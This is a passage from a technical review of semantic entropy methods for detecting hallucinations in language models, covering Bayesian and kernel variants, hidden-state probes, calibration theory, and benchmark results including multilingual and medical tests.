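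The number of possible meanings is unknown, so Ciosek and colleagues used 200 training questions from each dataset to estimate how often each number occurs. They also used an answer's token probabilities to set a lower limit on the probability of its meaning, so even one answer can be informative. If a sampled answer has a probability of 0.97, its meaning has at least that probability, and all other meanings share at most 0.03.

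The Bayesian method keeps drawing answers until the posterior variance of the entropy falls below a chosen threshold, so it draws more answers for hard questions than for easy ones. Across three models and four datasets, it matched the detection quality of the 2024 method with 59% of the samples on average. Its advantage was greatest when there were few samples. With a fixed two answers per question from Llama 3.2 3B on TriviaQA, its AUROC was 0.768, compared with 0.699 for counting. With five answers, the figures were 0.792 and 0.775. It did not always beat simpler measures. For Mistral Small 24B on SQuAD, a set of questions written about Wikipedia passages, the probability of one low-temperature answer had an AUROC of 0.698, compared with 0.667 for the Bayesian method with two answers.

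Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hallucination Detection*, extended the approach in two ways. They estimate the likely number of meanings for each question from how improbable the important words in the model's first answer were. They also search for other meanings by replacing an important word with one of the three next most probable words and letting the model finish the sentence. They weight the new answer by the probability the model had given the substituted word, so that forced alternatives count less than spontaneous ones.

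With an average of two answers per question, the mean AUROC over 12 combinations of model and dataset was 0.80. Ordinary semantic entropy reached 0.70 with two answers and needed five to reach 0.80. On TriviaQA with Llama 3.1 8B, removing the deliberate search lowered the AUROC from 0.855 to 0.823, and giving every question the same number of answers lowered it to 0.798.

These scores are hard to compare with other studies' scores. Sun and colleagues drew three answers to each question and counted the question as a hallucination if any of them contradicted the reference. A question with varied answers is more likely to have at least one wrong answer among three, so this definition favours any measure of variation. The comparison between their method and ordinary semantic entropy is fairer, because both were scored against the same labels.

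### Degrees of similarity

Hard clusters can put "1998" as far from "1 October 1998" as from "2005". Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, replace the clusters with a table of similarities between every pair of answers. They scale the table so that its diagonal adds up to 1, then apply Shannon's formula to its eigenvalues, which summarise how many independent directions the answers spread in. The result is the von Neumann entropy, a quantity from quantum physics.

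For two answers with a similarity of $s$ between 0 and 1, the table and its eigenvalues are

$$K = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & s \\ s & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1+s}{2},\ \frac{1-s}{2}$$

Unrelated answers ($s = 0$) give 0.69 nats, a similarity of 0.8 gives 0.33, and identical answers give 0. When answers form strict clusters, with full similarity inside each cluster and none between them, the result equals ordinary semantic entropy.

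To fill in the table, Nikitin and colleagues run an entailment model on each pair of answers in both directions, scoring entailment as 1, neutral as 0.5 and contradiction as 0. If the model classifies the full date as entailing the year, and the reverse as neutral, the pair scores 1.5 out of 2. The heat kernel then spreads similarity through the network of answers, so that two answers count as more similar if both resemble a third.

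The heat-kernel version had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy in 72% of 60 combinations of model and dataset. For Llama 2 70B Chat on TriviaQA, it scored 0.84 and semantic entropy scored 0.77. The gain may depend on the length of the answers. When Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues asked Llama 2 7B to answer TriviaQA questions as briefly as possible, the heat-kernel version scored 0.815 and semantic entropy scored 0.817. Very short answers probably leave less room for partial overlap in meaning.

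Kernel Language Entropy gives a finer scale than semantic entropy and depends less on individual clustering decisions. It still needs about ten answers and compares all 45 pairs of them. It does not recover meanings missing from those answers, and its maximum for ten answers is still ln 10.

Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, allow each answer to belong partly to several groups, which removes the effect of the order in which software sorts them. They also replace Shannon's formula with Rényi entropy, which has an adjustable setting, $a$:

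$$H_a = \frac{1}{1-a} \ln \sum_i \lambda_i^a$$

Lowering $a$ gives rare meanings more weight relative to common ones. For a 90–10 split between two meanings, the entropy is 0.47 nats at $a = 0.5$ and 0.20 at $a = 2$. Li and Du report more stable estimates than earlier methods, especially from few samples. They combine entailment scores with sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts on similar topics close together. Using embeddings alone would be risky because contradictory statements can have similar embeddings, as might the drug targets G12C and G12D.

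### Reading entropy from hidden states

In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) train a detector that, once trained, doesn't need repeated sampling. As a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. The detector is a probe, a small classifier that takes a hidden state as input, and it predicts whether the model's answers would vary in meaning if sampled repeatedly.

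Training starts with a set of questions. For each one, the model generates a single answer, taking the most probable token at every step, and the researchers store a hidden state. They then sample ten answers at temperature 1 and compute the discrete semantic entropy. This procedure doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

The next step turns the entropies into two labels, high and low. The researchers choose the threshold $\gamma$ that makes each group as uniform as possible:

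$$\gamma^* = \arg\min_\gamma \left[ \sum_{H_j < \gamma} (H_j - \bar{H}_{\text{low}})^2 + \sum_{H_j \geq \gamma} (H_j - \bar{H}_{\text{high}})^2 \right]$$

where $H_j$ is the entropy of question $j$ and each $\bar{H}$ is the average of its group. If four questions had entropies of 0, 0.33, 1.61 and 1.83, the threshold would fall between 0.33 and 1.61. The probe is then a logistic regression,

$$P(\text{high} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

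where $h$ is the hidden state and training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. After training, the probe needs only one multiplication for each number in the hidden state, plus a sum.

Kossen and colleagues read the hidden state both at the last token of the answer, just before the end marker, and at the last token of the input, before the model has written anything. Reading at the input could let a system decline a risky question without generating an answer. It worked only slightly less well than reading at the end of the answer, which suggests that much of the information about how widely the answers will vary is present before the first word.

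The researchers tested five models on four question sets, usually without accompanying passages. For short answers, the probes separated high from low entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, and later layers generally worked better. For full-sentence answers, the best layers were more often in the middle, perhaps because the last layers deal mainly with the next word. One very high score, on BioASQ, reflects the dataset's many yes-or-no questions. These tend to have low entropy because few answers are possible, so a probe can score well by recognising the question type. In a separate check, the predicted entropy fell when the researchers added a passage containing the answer.

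Predicting entropy is useful here only if it helps find wrong answers, so the entropy probes were mainly compared with accuracy probes, which use the same kind of classifier but learn from answers labelled right or wrong. On new questions from the datasets used in training, the two performed about equally: average differences ranged from 2.8 AUROC points in favour of the entropy probes to 2.0 points against them. On datasets not used in training, the entropy probes did better for every model, by 2.2 to 10.5 points.

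Kossen and colleagues suggest that uncertainty is a property of the model itself, whereas correctness also depends on outside facts and imperfect labels. An accuracy probe may learn shortcuts that hold only in one dataset, such as recognising a subject on which the model usually does well. In support of this, they found that hidden states predicted entropy more accurately than they predicted correctness.

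Full sampling was still better than the probes at finding wrong answers on unfamiliar datasets, though it took roughly ten times as much computation. The researchers thought that more training data could narrow the gap, since any questions can be used. But better training would not remove the faults in the labels. If a model repeats the same false answer ten times, the training procedure labels that question as low entropy, and the probe learns to treat it as safe.

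### Probes since 2024

*SEReDeEP* (2025) uses semantic entropy probes to look for hallucinations in systems that retrieve documents before answering. To make the training labels, it counts two answers as matching only when DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both classify them as entailing each other. This should reduce false matches, but it will also treat more paraphrases as different answers, which raises some of the entropies.

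In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) tested whether entropy and accuracy probes work better together. They tested four newer models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on TriviaQA and two sets of medical questions. Both probes take the hidden state of the question as input, so using them together still requires only one pass through the model. A second logistic regression combines their scores. Averaged over the four models, the combination detected wrong answers better than the entropy probe alone on all three datasets.

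Adding an accuracy probe also helped full semantic entropy, because the two scores carry different information. Their rank correlation on TriviaQA was only 0.34 to 0.54. Semantic entropy had the higher AUROC for Llama 3.2 3B (0.884 against 0.813), while the accuracy probe had the higher AUROC for Qwen3 4B (0.888 against 0.844). Many of Qwen's answers, both right and wrong, had an entropy of zero, and the accuracy probe could still tell some of the right ones from the wrong ones. However, the accuracy probe needs answers labeled as right or wrong, which semantic entropy probes were designed to avoid. Phillips and colleagues caution that larger models and longer answers may behave differently.

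## Why semantic entropy should predict wrong answers, and how well it does

Semantic entropy can predict errors only if varied answers tend to be wrong. The usual reason to expect this is calibration, meaning that the probability a model gives an answer matches how often such answers are right.

### From varied answers to wrong answers

Suppose a model is calibrated over meanings, and take all the questions on which it gives one meaning a probability of 0.6, another 0.3 and a third 0.1. Calibration implies that the most probable meaning is right on 60% of those questions, the next on 30% and the last on 10%. If the model always gives its most probable answer, it is wrong 40% of the time. If it draws an answer at random, it is right with probability $0.6^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.46$ and wrong 54% of the time. In general, if the meanings have probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$, the two error rates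 are

$$e_{\text{top}} = 1 - \max_i p_i, \qquad e_{\text{sample}} = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2$$

Low semantic entropy limits a calibrated model's error rate, whether the model gives its most probable meaning or samples an answer. Entropy is the average of the surprises $-\ln p_i$, and the most probable meaning has the smallest surprise, so its probability is at least $e^{-\text{SE}}$. The probability that a sampled answer is correct, $\sum_i p_i^2$, is also at least $e^{-\text{SE}}$. A calibrated model with a semantic entropy of 0.1 nats is therefore wrong at most 10% of the time with either method. At 0.90 nats, the entropy of a 60–30–10 split over three meanings, the limit is 59%.

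High entropy implies errors, but entropy does not perfectly rank questions by how likely the top answer is to be wrong. An even split between two meanings has an entropy of 0.69 nats, and the top answer is wrong half the time. A model that gives one meaning a probability of 0.6 and four others 0.1 each has a higher entropy, 1.23 nats, but its top answer is wrong only 40% of the time.

Calibration also limits the AUROC that any such score can reach. Suppose a calibrated model is certain on half its questions and evenly split between two answers on the rest, so that it gets 75% right. All its wrong answers come from the split questions, but so do a third of its right answers, which have the same entropy as the wrong ones. If ties count as half, the AUROC is 0.83, even though the entropy is exact. An AUROC of 0.8 can therefore be close to the best possible.

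### Uncertainty about the truth

Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, looks like a way to reach the same conclusion without assuming calibration. Let $X$ be the input, $T$ the true answer and $K$ the number of possible answers. Any method of guessing $T$ from $X$ has an error rate $e$ that satisfies

$$H(T \mid X) \le -e \ln e - (1-e)\ln(1-e) + e \ln(K-1)$$

The left side is a conditional entropy, the average uncertainty about the true answer once the input is known. If it is 0.90 nats and there are three possible answers, any method of guessing will be wrong at least 36% of the time.

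Semantic entropy, however, measures uncertainty about the model's answer rather than about the true answer $T$. Farquhar and colleagues start from the entropy $H(Y \mid x)$, where $Y$ is the model's output, and then group the outputs by meaning. This entropy can differ from the entropy of $T$ by any amount. For example, the question "What is the capital of Australia?" has one right answer, so the uncertainty about the truth given the question is zero, and Fano's inequality allows an error rate of zero. A model may still spread its answers over three cities. Another model may answer "Sydney" every time, with a semantic entropy of zero and an error rate of 100%.

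Fano's inequality links the spread of a model's answers to its errors only if the model is calibrated. In that case, for someone who sees the probabilities the model gives to the possible meanings but cannot read the question or the answers, the uncertainty about which meaning is true equals the semantic entropy. This person's best guess is the most probable meaning, and the inequality sets a lower bound on the error rate, averaged over questions.

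Detecting errors does not require full calibration, because AUROC depends only on ranking. Suppose a model gives its top answer a probability of 0.95 on questions where it is right 70% of the time, and 0.80 where it is right 50% of the time. The model is badly overconfident, but if the remaining probability goes to one other answer in each case, the entropies are 0.20 and 0.50 nats, which rank the two groups correctly. Because of the overconfidence, however, the entropy can't be used to read off an error rate.

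Calibration also depends on the sampling temperature, so a model can be calibrated at one temperature but not at all of them. If the three answers in the 60–30–10 example are single tokens, sampling at a temperature of 0.5 changes the split to about 78–20–2. The top answer is still wrong 40% of the time, although its new probability implies an error rate of about 22%.

### Chat training

Language models first learn to predict the next token of existing text, and the usual training loss is lowest when their probabilities match the frequencies in that text. This gives some reason to expect calibration where the text is reliable, but when most of the text repeats a misconception, training makes the model likely to repeat it too.

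Chat training then pushes a model towards answers that people or automatic graders prefer, which can undo calibration. Suppose a grader gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one. On the questions with a 60–30–10 split, a model that samples from its probabilities scores 0.46 on average, while one that always gives the most probable answer scores 0.60. The average reward is highest when the model puts all its probability on that answer, which reduces the entropy to zero even though the model is still wrong 40% of the time.

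Recent chat-trained models provide some indirect evidence. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) asked models for the capitals of countries, counties and other places in five languages. Mistral 24B's accuracy fell from 80% in English to 29% in Urdu, while the entropy of its first answer token rose from 0.33 to 1.76, as it should in a calibrated model. But this is token entropy, not semantic entropy, and Datta and colleagues attribute the increase to the tokenizer splitting Urdu into many rare tokens, which would raise token entropy regardless of the model's accuracy.

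A direct test of calibration would compare each meaning's share of the samples with how often that meaning is right. For example, a calibrated model that expresses the same meaning in all ten samples should seldom be wrong. A good AUROC cannot replace this test, because an overconfident model can also have a good AUROC.

### The 2024 results

Farquhar and colleagues established semantic entropy as a detector of wrong answers by testing it on six open models: LLaMA 2 Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, Falcon Instruct with 7 and 40 billion, and Mistral Instruct with 7 billion. They used 400 test questions from each of five datasets: TriviaQA, SQuAD, BioASQ, NQ-Open and SVAMP, which contains elementary arithmetic word problems. GPT-4 compared each model's low-temperature answer with the reference answer and marked it right or wrong.

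The researchers left out the passages that accompany some of these questions because models given the passages got too many answers right for a useful study of confabulation. The results therefore apply to models answering from memory.

| Method | What it uses | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | ten sampled answers, grouped by meaning | 0.790 |
| P(True) | the probability the model gives to its own answer being true, after it sees the sampled answers and some solved examples | 0.698 |
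| Naive entropy | token probabilities of the sampled answers, without grouping | 0.691 |
| Embedding regression | a classifier that reads the model's final hidden state and learns from answers labelled right or wrong | 0.687 |

These are averages over 30 combinations of model and dataset. Naive entropy was computed from the same ten answers as semantic entropy, so the ten-point gap between them is good evidence that grouping by meaning helped with these sentence-length answers.

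Semantic entropy scored between 0.78 and 0.81 for every model family and size. P(True) seemed to improve as models grew, and Farquhar and colleagues thought it might become more competitive for very capable models. Embedding regression did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset. Semantic entropy avoids this problem because it needs no training labels.

The scores count every wrong answer, including consistent errors that semantic entropy cannot detect, so Farquhar and colleagues call them a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations. They also suggest that confabulations are a principal category of error, because semantic entropy outperformed embedding regression, which can learn to detect errors of any kind. This inference is weak, because embedding regression is a simple classifier trained on only 400 questions per dataset and may have done worse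 for reasons unrelated to the kinds of error.

The score can be used to refuse the questions with the highest entropy. Rejection accuracy at 80%, for example, is the share of right answers among the 80% of questions with the lowest entropy. The paper averages such figures over all cut-offs to get the area under the rejection accuracy curve (AURAC), and semantic entropy had the highest AURAC as well. AURAC doesn't count the right answers lost by refusing. If the calibrated model that is certain on half its questions and evenly split on the rest refuses all the split ones, its accuracy rises from 75% to 100%, but it withholds a third of the right answers it would have given.

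The researchers tested discrete semantic entropy on longer text using the 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies, 45 of which were false. It had a higher AUROC and AURAC than both a version of P(True) and a method that simply asked GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. When the researchers rejected up to 20% of the claims, the remaining claims were most accurate with semantic entropy. Beyond 20%, P(True) was slightly better. A perfect detector that rejected 30 false claims, or 20% of the total, would have raised accuracy from 70% to 88%. The claims covered only 21 people, with several about each, so the comparison is less certain than it would be with 150 independent claims.

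### Medical exam questions

In 2025, Penny-Dimri, Bachmann and colleagues applied the method to GPT-4o in *Measuring large language model uncertainty in women's health using semantic entropy*. They started with 1,824 questions derived from the membership exams of the UK's Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists, then removed 98 that did not suit short answers and 56 that needed an image or table. They put each of the remaining 1,670 questions to the model ten times.

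Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.76 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 0.78). Perplexity, which is higher when the model assigned lower probabilities to its own tokens, had an AUROC of 0.62. Discrete semantic entropy did about as well as the full version. The AUROC for semantic entropy is close to the 2024 average, here with a stronger model and a specialised subject.

Certified obstetricians and gynaecologists also judged the answers to 105 of the questions. On these, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.97, while perplexity had 0.57, with an interval that included chance (0.5). Better labels may explain part of the rise from 0.76, since wrongly marked answers pull an AUROC towards 0.5. To explain all of it, marking errors unrelated to entropy would have to affect about 22% of the answers marked right and 22% of those marked wrong. Right and wrong answers may also have been easier to tell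 apart on these 105 questions, so 0.76 is the safer estimate for exam questions in general.

Penny-Dimri and colleagues also report that semantic clustering succeeded on only 30% of the questions, although the scores remained informative where it was incomplete. On the other questions, the answers were not fully grouped by meaning, so variation in wording may have contributed to the advantage over perplexity. This makes it harder to credit that advantage to semantic entropy as defined.

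### Languages with less training data

Datta and colleagues tested whether error detection gets worse in languages with less training text. They translated questions about capitals, countries and official languages from English into German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, with roughly 2,400 to 2,500 questions of each type per language. They also used multiple-choice questions in science and the humanities, in every language except Urdu. They tested four instruction-tuned Mistral and LLaMA models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

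Their version of semantic entropy used 20 samples instead of 10, and grouped answers by the similarity of their sentence embeddings instead of by entailment. Two answers went in the same cluster if their similarity exceeded 0.75, a threshold that native speakers helped choose. Using embeddings avoids the need for an entailment model in every language, but risks merging contradictory answers.

The table shows averages over the four models for the questions about capitals. The last column is for a classifier trained on the model's internal activations for labelled answers in the same language.

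| Language | Answers right | AUROC, semantic entropy | AUROC, trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 77% | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| German | 64% | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Hindi | 32% | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Bengali | 28% | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Urdu | 26% | 0.59 | 0.70 |

From English to Urdu, the models' accuracy fell by 66%, while the AUROC of semantic entropy fell by 17%, from 0.71 to 0.59. Datta and colleagues conclude that detectors' performance declines much less than the models' accuracy. This comparison understates the detector's decline because an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, so even a fall from 0.71 to chance would be a drop of only 30%. The fall to 0.59 removed more than half of the detector's advantage over chance.

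Some of that drop probably comes from faulty labels. The software marked an answer right only if it contained the text of the reference answer. When people checked 50 LLaMA 70B answers about capitals in each language, they agreed with the software on 90% in English but only 80 to 82% in the other languages. Most of the software's mistakes outside English came from marking right answers wrong because they used a variant spelling.

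The other results were less uniform. On the questions about countries, the average AUROC fell from 0.77 in English to between 0.68 and 0.70 in the other languages. On the questions about official languages, it stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 in every language. On the questions about capitals, LLaMA 70B's AUROC fell only from 0.71 in English to 0.69 in Urdu, although its accuracy fell from 86% to 31%. Mistral 7B's AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.53, close to chance. On multiple-choice questions, AUROC was low even in English, at 0.62 for science and 0.61 for the humanities. Reducing the number of samples to 15 or 10 made little difference, so the lower scores are not due to too few samples.

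### Two benchmarks from 2026

Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets, with the same model answers and the same labels for each detector. Apart from question answering, the tasks included summaries, mathematics, computer code and choosing software tools. GPT-4o-mini labelled each answer as right, hallucinated or an abstention, and the comparison excluded the abstentions. On question answering, averaged over eight datasets, semantic entropy did worse than perplexity, which needs only one answer:

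| AUROC on question answering | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Perplexity | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| SAPLMA | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.74 |

SAPLMA is a small neural-network classifier that takes a model's hidden states as input. It was trained on labelled answers to questions from the same dataset as the test questions, an advantage semantic entropy lacks. Even so, it beat semantic entropy by 10 to 22 points in these tests, which counts against the argument that, because semantic entropy beats a trained classifier, confabulations must be the main kind of error.

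The scores behind the average also differ widely between types of question. On TriviaQA, which was part of the 2024 study, semantic entropy scored 0.79 for Llama 3.2 3B and 0.72 for Qwen3 8B. On the two multiple-choice sets, it scored only 0.52 and 0.55 for Qwen3 8B. An option letter such as "B" gives an entailment model almost nothing to compare. Li and colleagues say they replaced the letters with the option text for another entailment-based detector, but they don't mention doing this for semantic entropy.

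Their implementation also draws five answers instead of the original's ten, and uses a RoBERTa entailment model because the DeBERTa one did not run on their system. It weights each sampled answer by its likelihood. If that likelihood is the total over all tokens, as the description suggests, the measure misses most of the variation between long answers. For example, two contradictory answers of 40 tokens each, with total log-probabilities of −20 and −25, would have weights of 99.3% and 0.7%, which gives an entropy of 0.04 nats. With the length normalisation of the 2024 method, the weights would be 53% and 47%, and the entropy 0.69. This could help explain why semantic entropy scored about 0.51 on mathematics with both Llama models, since the prompts asked for step-by-step solutions.

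Many of the AUROCs in the main results are just above 0.5, but none is below it. Useless detectors should score below 0.5 about as often as above it, so the direction of some scores may have been reversed after the fact. If so, an AUROC of 0.51 could mean that higher entropy was very slightly associated with right answers.

*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) openly reports such a reversal. For this smaller benchmark, Cherif put 150 questions to four instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, for a total of 600 answers. Fifty questions came from each of three sets: TruthfulQA (questions designed to elicit common misconceptions), Natural Questions (real search queries) and ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions). Cherif drew five samples per question at a temperature of 0.7 and used the discrete version of semantic entropy. Right answers tended to have higher entropy than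 wrong ones, so Cherif reversed the score, which changed the AUROC from 0.473 to the published 0.527.

That pooled AUROC mostly reflects differences between the datasets. The models got 93% of answers wrong on TruthfulQA, 74% on Natural Questions and 2.5% on ARC-Challenge. About three quarters of the right answers therefore came from ARC-Challenge, and nearly all the wrong ones came from the other two datasets. If ARC-Challenge's multiple-choice format makes answers vary more, the pooled AUROC will fall even if entropy predicts wrong answers within each dataset.

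The separate results support this reading. Undoing the reversal gives an AUROC of 0.30 on ARC-Challenge, but that set had only five wrong answers in 200. On TruthfulQA, the original score had an AUROC of 0.55, which is weak but in the expected direction. For Qwen2.5 3B, the largest of the four models, the AUROC was 0.69 on TruthfulQA and 0.62 on Natural Questions. These two figures are also uncertain, because each comes from only 50 answers and very few of the TruthfulQA answers were right.

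Cherif also found that the reversed score was the best calibrated of the six detectors tested, with an average gap of 0.083 between predicted and observed rates of hallucination. This refers to the calibration of a detector's score, which is separate from a model's calibration over meanings. Since 57% of the 600 answers were wrong, a detector that gave every answer a score of 0.57 would have no gap, but it could not tell right answers from wrong ones.

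Cherif attributes the reversal to small models converging on common misconceptions when they are wrong and phrasing their right answers in more varied ways. The calibration argument would fail for such a model, because its most consistent answers would be its least reliable. But this explanation fits the results for each dataset poorly, because on TruthfulQA, the dataset built around misconceptions, the original score predicted errors in the expected direction.

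## Where entropy and error come apart

A question can have low or high semantic entropy, and the model's answer can be right or wrong, which gives four combinations:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Low entropy | LLaMA 2 Chat 70B names Portugal every time as the home of fado. | Falcon 40B names Charles Dickens as the creator of Sergeant Cuff, with an entropy of zero. |
| High entropy | A model asked to name a continent picks a different one each time. | LLaMA 2 Chat 70B gives conflicting accounts of what the protein STARD10 does. |

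A detector based on semantic entropy works on the fado and STARD10 examples, but it misses the error about Sergeant Cuff and wrongly flags the answer about the continents as an error.

Some correct answers with high entropy are lucky guesses. For example, a model that alternates between G12C and G12D when asked for the target of sotorasib may happen to give the correct answer, G12C. A warning is reasonable in that case. In the continents example, however, none of the model's answers is wrong.

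### Errors that repeat

A consistent error is a wrong answer that a model gives with the same meaning in all or nearly all samples. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took a model's answer at temperature 0 and sampled 15 more at temperature 0.5. They counted a wrong answer as self-consistent only if all 16 had the same meaning by the entailment test. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on TriviaQA and on SciQ, a set of science questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that changed between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

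On four models and both datasets, semantic entropy separated the changeable errors from right answers with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, but the AUROC for self-consistent errors was 0.36 to 0.54. Much of this gap follows from the definitions. All samples agree in a self-consistent error, so its entropy is zero and no right answer can score lower. If a share $q$ of the right answers show some variation, the AUROC for these errors is $(1-q)/2$, which cannot exceed 0.5. The lowest figure, for a Mistral model on SciQ, corresponds to variation in about 27% of the right answers. Two figures exceed 0.5, which suggests that the entropies were computed from different samples, or with a different formula, than the labels were.

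The AUROC over all errors is a weighted average of these two scores. If $c$ is the share of errors that are consistent,

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{all}} = c \times \text{AUROC}_{\text{consistent}} + (1-c) \times \text{AUROC}_{\text{changeable}}$$

For Qwen2.5 7B on TriviaQA, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.45 for consistent errors and 0.91 for other errors. Suppose a model with these scores makes 50 errors in 100 questions, 10 of them consistent. Its overall AUROC is 0.82. If a larger model with the same two scores makes the same 10 consistent errors but only 10 others, the overall AUROC falls to 0.68. Semantic entropy can therefore become worse at detecting errors as models improve.

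Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, report that in some datasets nearly half of repeated answers are wrong. They tested Qwen3 8B and Baidu's ERNIE 21B on TriviaQA and on CSQA, a set of factual questions in Chinese. The paper's precision figures imply that, where all of Qwen's answers agreed, about 44% were wrong on CSQA and 25% on TriviaQA. For ERNIE, the shares were about 23% and 14%.

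### A single cluster in newer models

Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, tested semantic entropy on GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B. By default, they drew ten answers to each question at temperature 1. They used GPT-4.1 to judge which answers were hallucinations. The last column of the table gives the AUROC on GPT-5.4 for standard semantic entropy, the version that counts answers.

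| Benchmark | Task | Examples | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA Omni Finance | finance and law questions from AA-Omniscience | 200 | 0.51 |
| AmbigQA | ambiguous questions with several accepted answers | 198 | 0.62 |
| HotpotQA | questions that require combining several facts | 199 | 0.62 |
| SQuAD | questions about a Wikipedia passage | 200 | 0.48 |
| Financial Summaries | summaries of invented texts with easily confused names and figures | 171 | 0.49 |
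| Long-Text QA | five-part questions on long documents, with one part unanswerable | 30 | 0.62 |
| Cheque Generation | reading amounts from pictures of handwritten cheques | 154 | 0.50 |

Of the questions that produced a hallucination, between 39% (AmbigQA) and 99% (Financial Summaries) had all their samples in one cluster. Standard semantic entropy gives these questions a score of zero. Its AUROCs for GPT-5.4 are far below the 2024 average of 0.790, and four of the seven are within 0.02 of chance. The highest AUROC for any of the four models was 0.71, for GPT-5.1 on AmbigQA, while Llama's were between 0.49 and 0.56.

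The datasets are small, so individual figures are uncertain. On AmbigQA, GPT-4.1-mini had an AUROC of 0.63, with a 95% interval of 0.54 to 0.72. On the 30 examples of Long-Text QA, GPT-5.1 had an AUROC of 0.24, which is probably noise.

A bigger problem is that Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by embedding similarity instead of entailment. Two answers shared a cluster if their similarity reached a threshold, set between 0.80 and 0.95 for each dataset. Changing one digit may barely change an embedding. For one finance question, the correct answer was "December 15, 2022" and a hallucinated answer gave the same day in 2021. An entailment judge should separate those dates, but an embedding threshold might not, so some of the single clusters probably contain answers that contradict each other.

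The results for GPT-5.4 support this suspicion. When Pawar and colleagues dropped the clusters and computed von Neumann entropy from the same similarities, the AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.75 on Financial Summaries and from 0.50 to 0.77 on the cheques. The answers had varied informatively, but the threshold had hidden the variation. The change did not help everywhere, since the AUROC for GPT-4.1-mini was only 0.47 and 0.58 on the same two tasks. Whole summaries are also hard to judge with a single comparison, which is why Farquhar and colleagues split paragraphs into claims. So although the 99% is good evidence of how many errors this version of the method missed, it only weakly indicates how many the models repeated.

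### Errors that build on earlier errors

In longer texts, one error can make the next more consistent. Suppose a model writing a biography assigns similar probabilities to Leeds and York as the place where a chemist studied. If it wrongly writes "Leeds", it may then name a Leeds professor as her supervisor with little uncertainty.

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured this effect in four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, using web searches to find unsupported claims. Depending on the model, mean semantic entropy was 0.26 to 0.37 nats for the first claim in a run of fabrications and 0.17 to 0.26 nats for the fabrications directly after it. The drop within each model was 28 to 34%. There were 2,858 first fabrications and 10,900 later ones. The tendency for one unsupported claim to follow another grew with model size. An unsupported claim was 1.08 times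 as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one in the smallest model, and 1.71 times as likely in the largest.

The lower average means that a fixed threshold will miss more of the follow-on errors. In the biography, a reviewer might get a warning about Leeds but not about the professor. The lower average does not prove that detection is worse later in a text, because detection also depends on the entropy of true claims at the same points.

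### How training narrows the answers

Rewarding right answers pushes a model to put all its probability on the most likely one, and human preferences can push it in the same direction. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, a 2026 paper on output diversity, cites evidence that annotators favour answers that an untuned model already gives high probability, even when others are equally correct. A reward that captured those preferences perfectly would still favour the typical answer, so collecting more preferences would not remove the bias.

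*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) compared the untuned and chat-trained versions of Qwen3 14B on TruthfulQA. All ten answers to a question fell into a single cluster on 1.0% of questions for the untuned model and 28.5% for the chat model. To find which training stage was responsible, Liu measured this share at each stage of another model, Zephyr. It was 0% before tuning, 1.5% after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and 4.0% after direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which it learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Other chat models ranged from 0.5% for Tulu 3 to 5.5% for Llama 3.2 3B, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the model and its training.

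The share of questions whose answers all fall into one cluster also depends on the clustering method. In Liu's main test of 790 questions, that share was 40% when answers were grouped by the word pairs they had in common, and 79% when they were grouped by embeddings. The comparison between untuned and chat models used word pairs, which track wording as well as meaning. Untuned models often vary more in style and length, so this comparison may overstate how much variety in meaning chat models lose.

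Preference training may not be the only cause. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, found that supervised fine-tuning also narrows the range of meanings, because the example answers are less varied than the model's pretraining text. The narrowing was worse in larger models. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that some models are too varied for a given dataset, and that fine-tuning can bring a model's diversity closer to the target whether it starts too high or too low.

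A narrower range of answers is harmful here only if the model's confidence exceeds its accuracy. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect untuned models to be calibrated over meanings, provided that a model can in effect predict from the question alone how its answers will divide among those meanings. The argument does not extend to models trained with rewards or preferences, which may or may not remain calibrated. Step-by-step reasoning can also break calibration, since a model may be unable to predict the result of a calculation before working through it.

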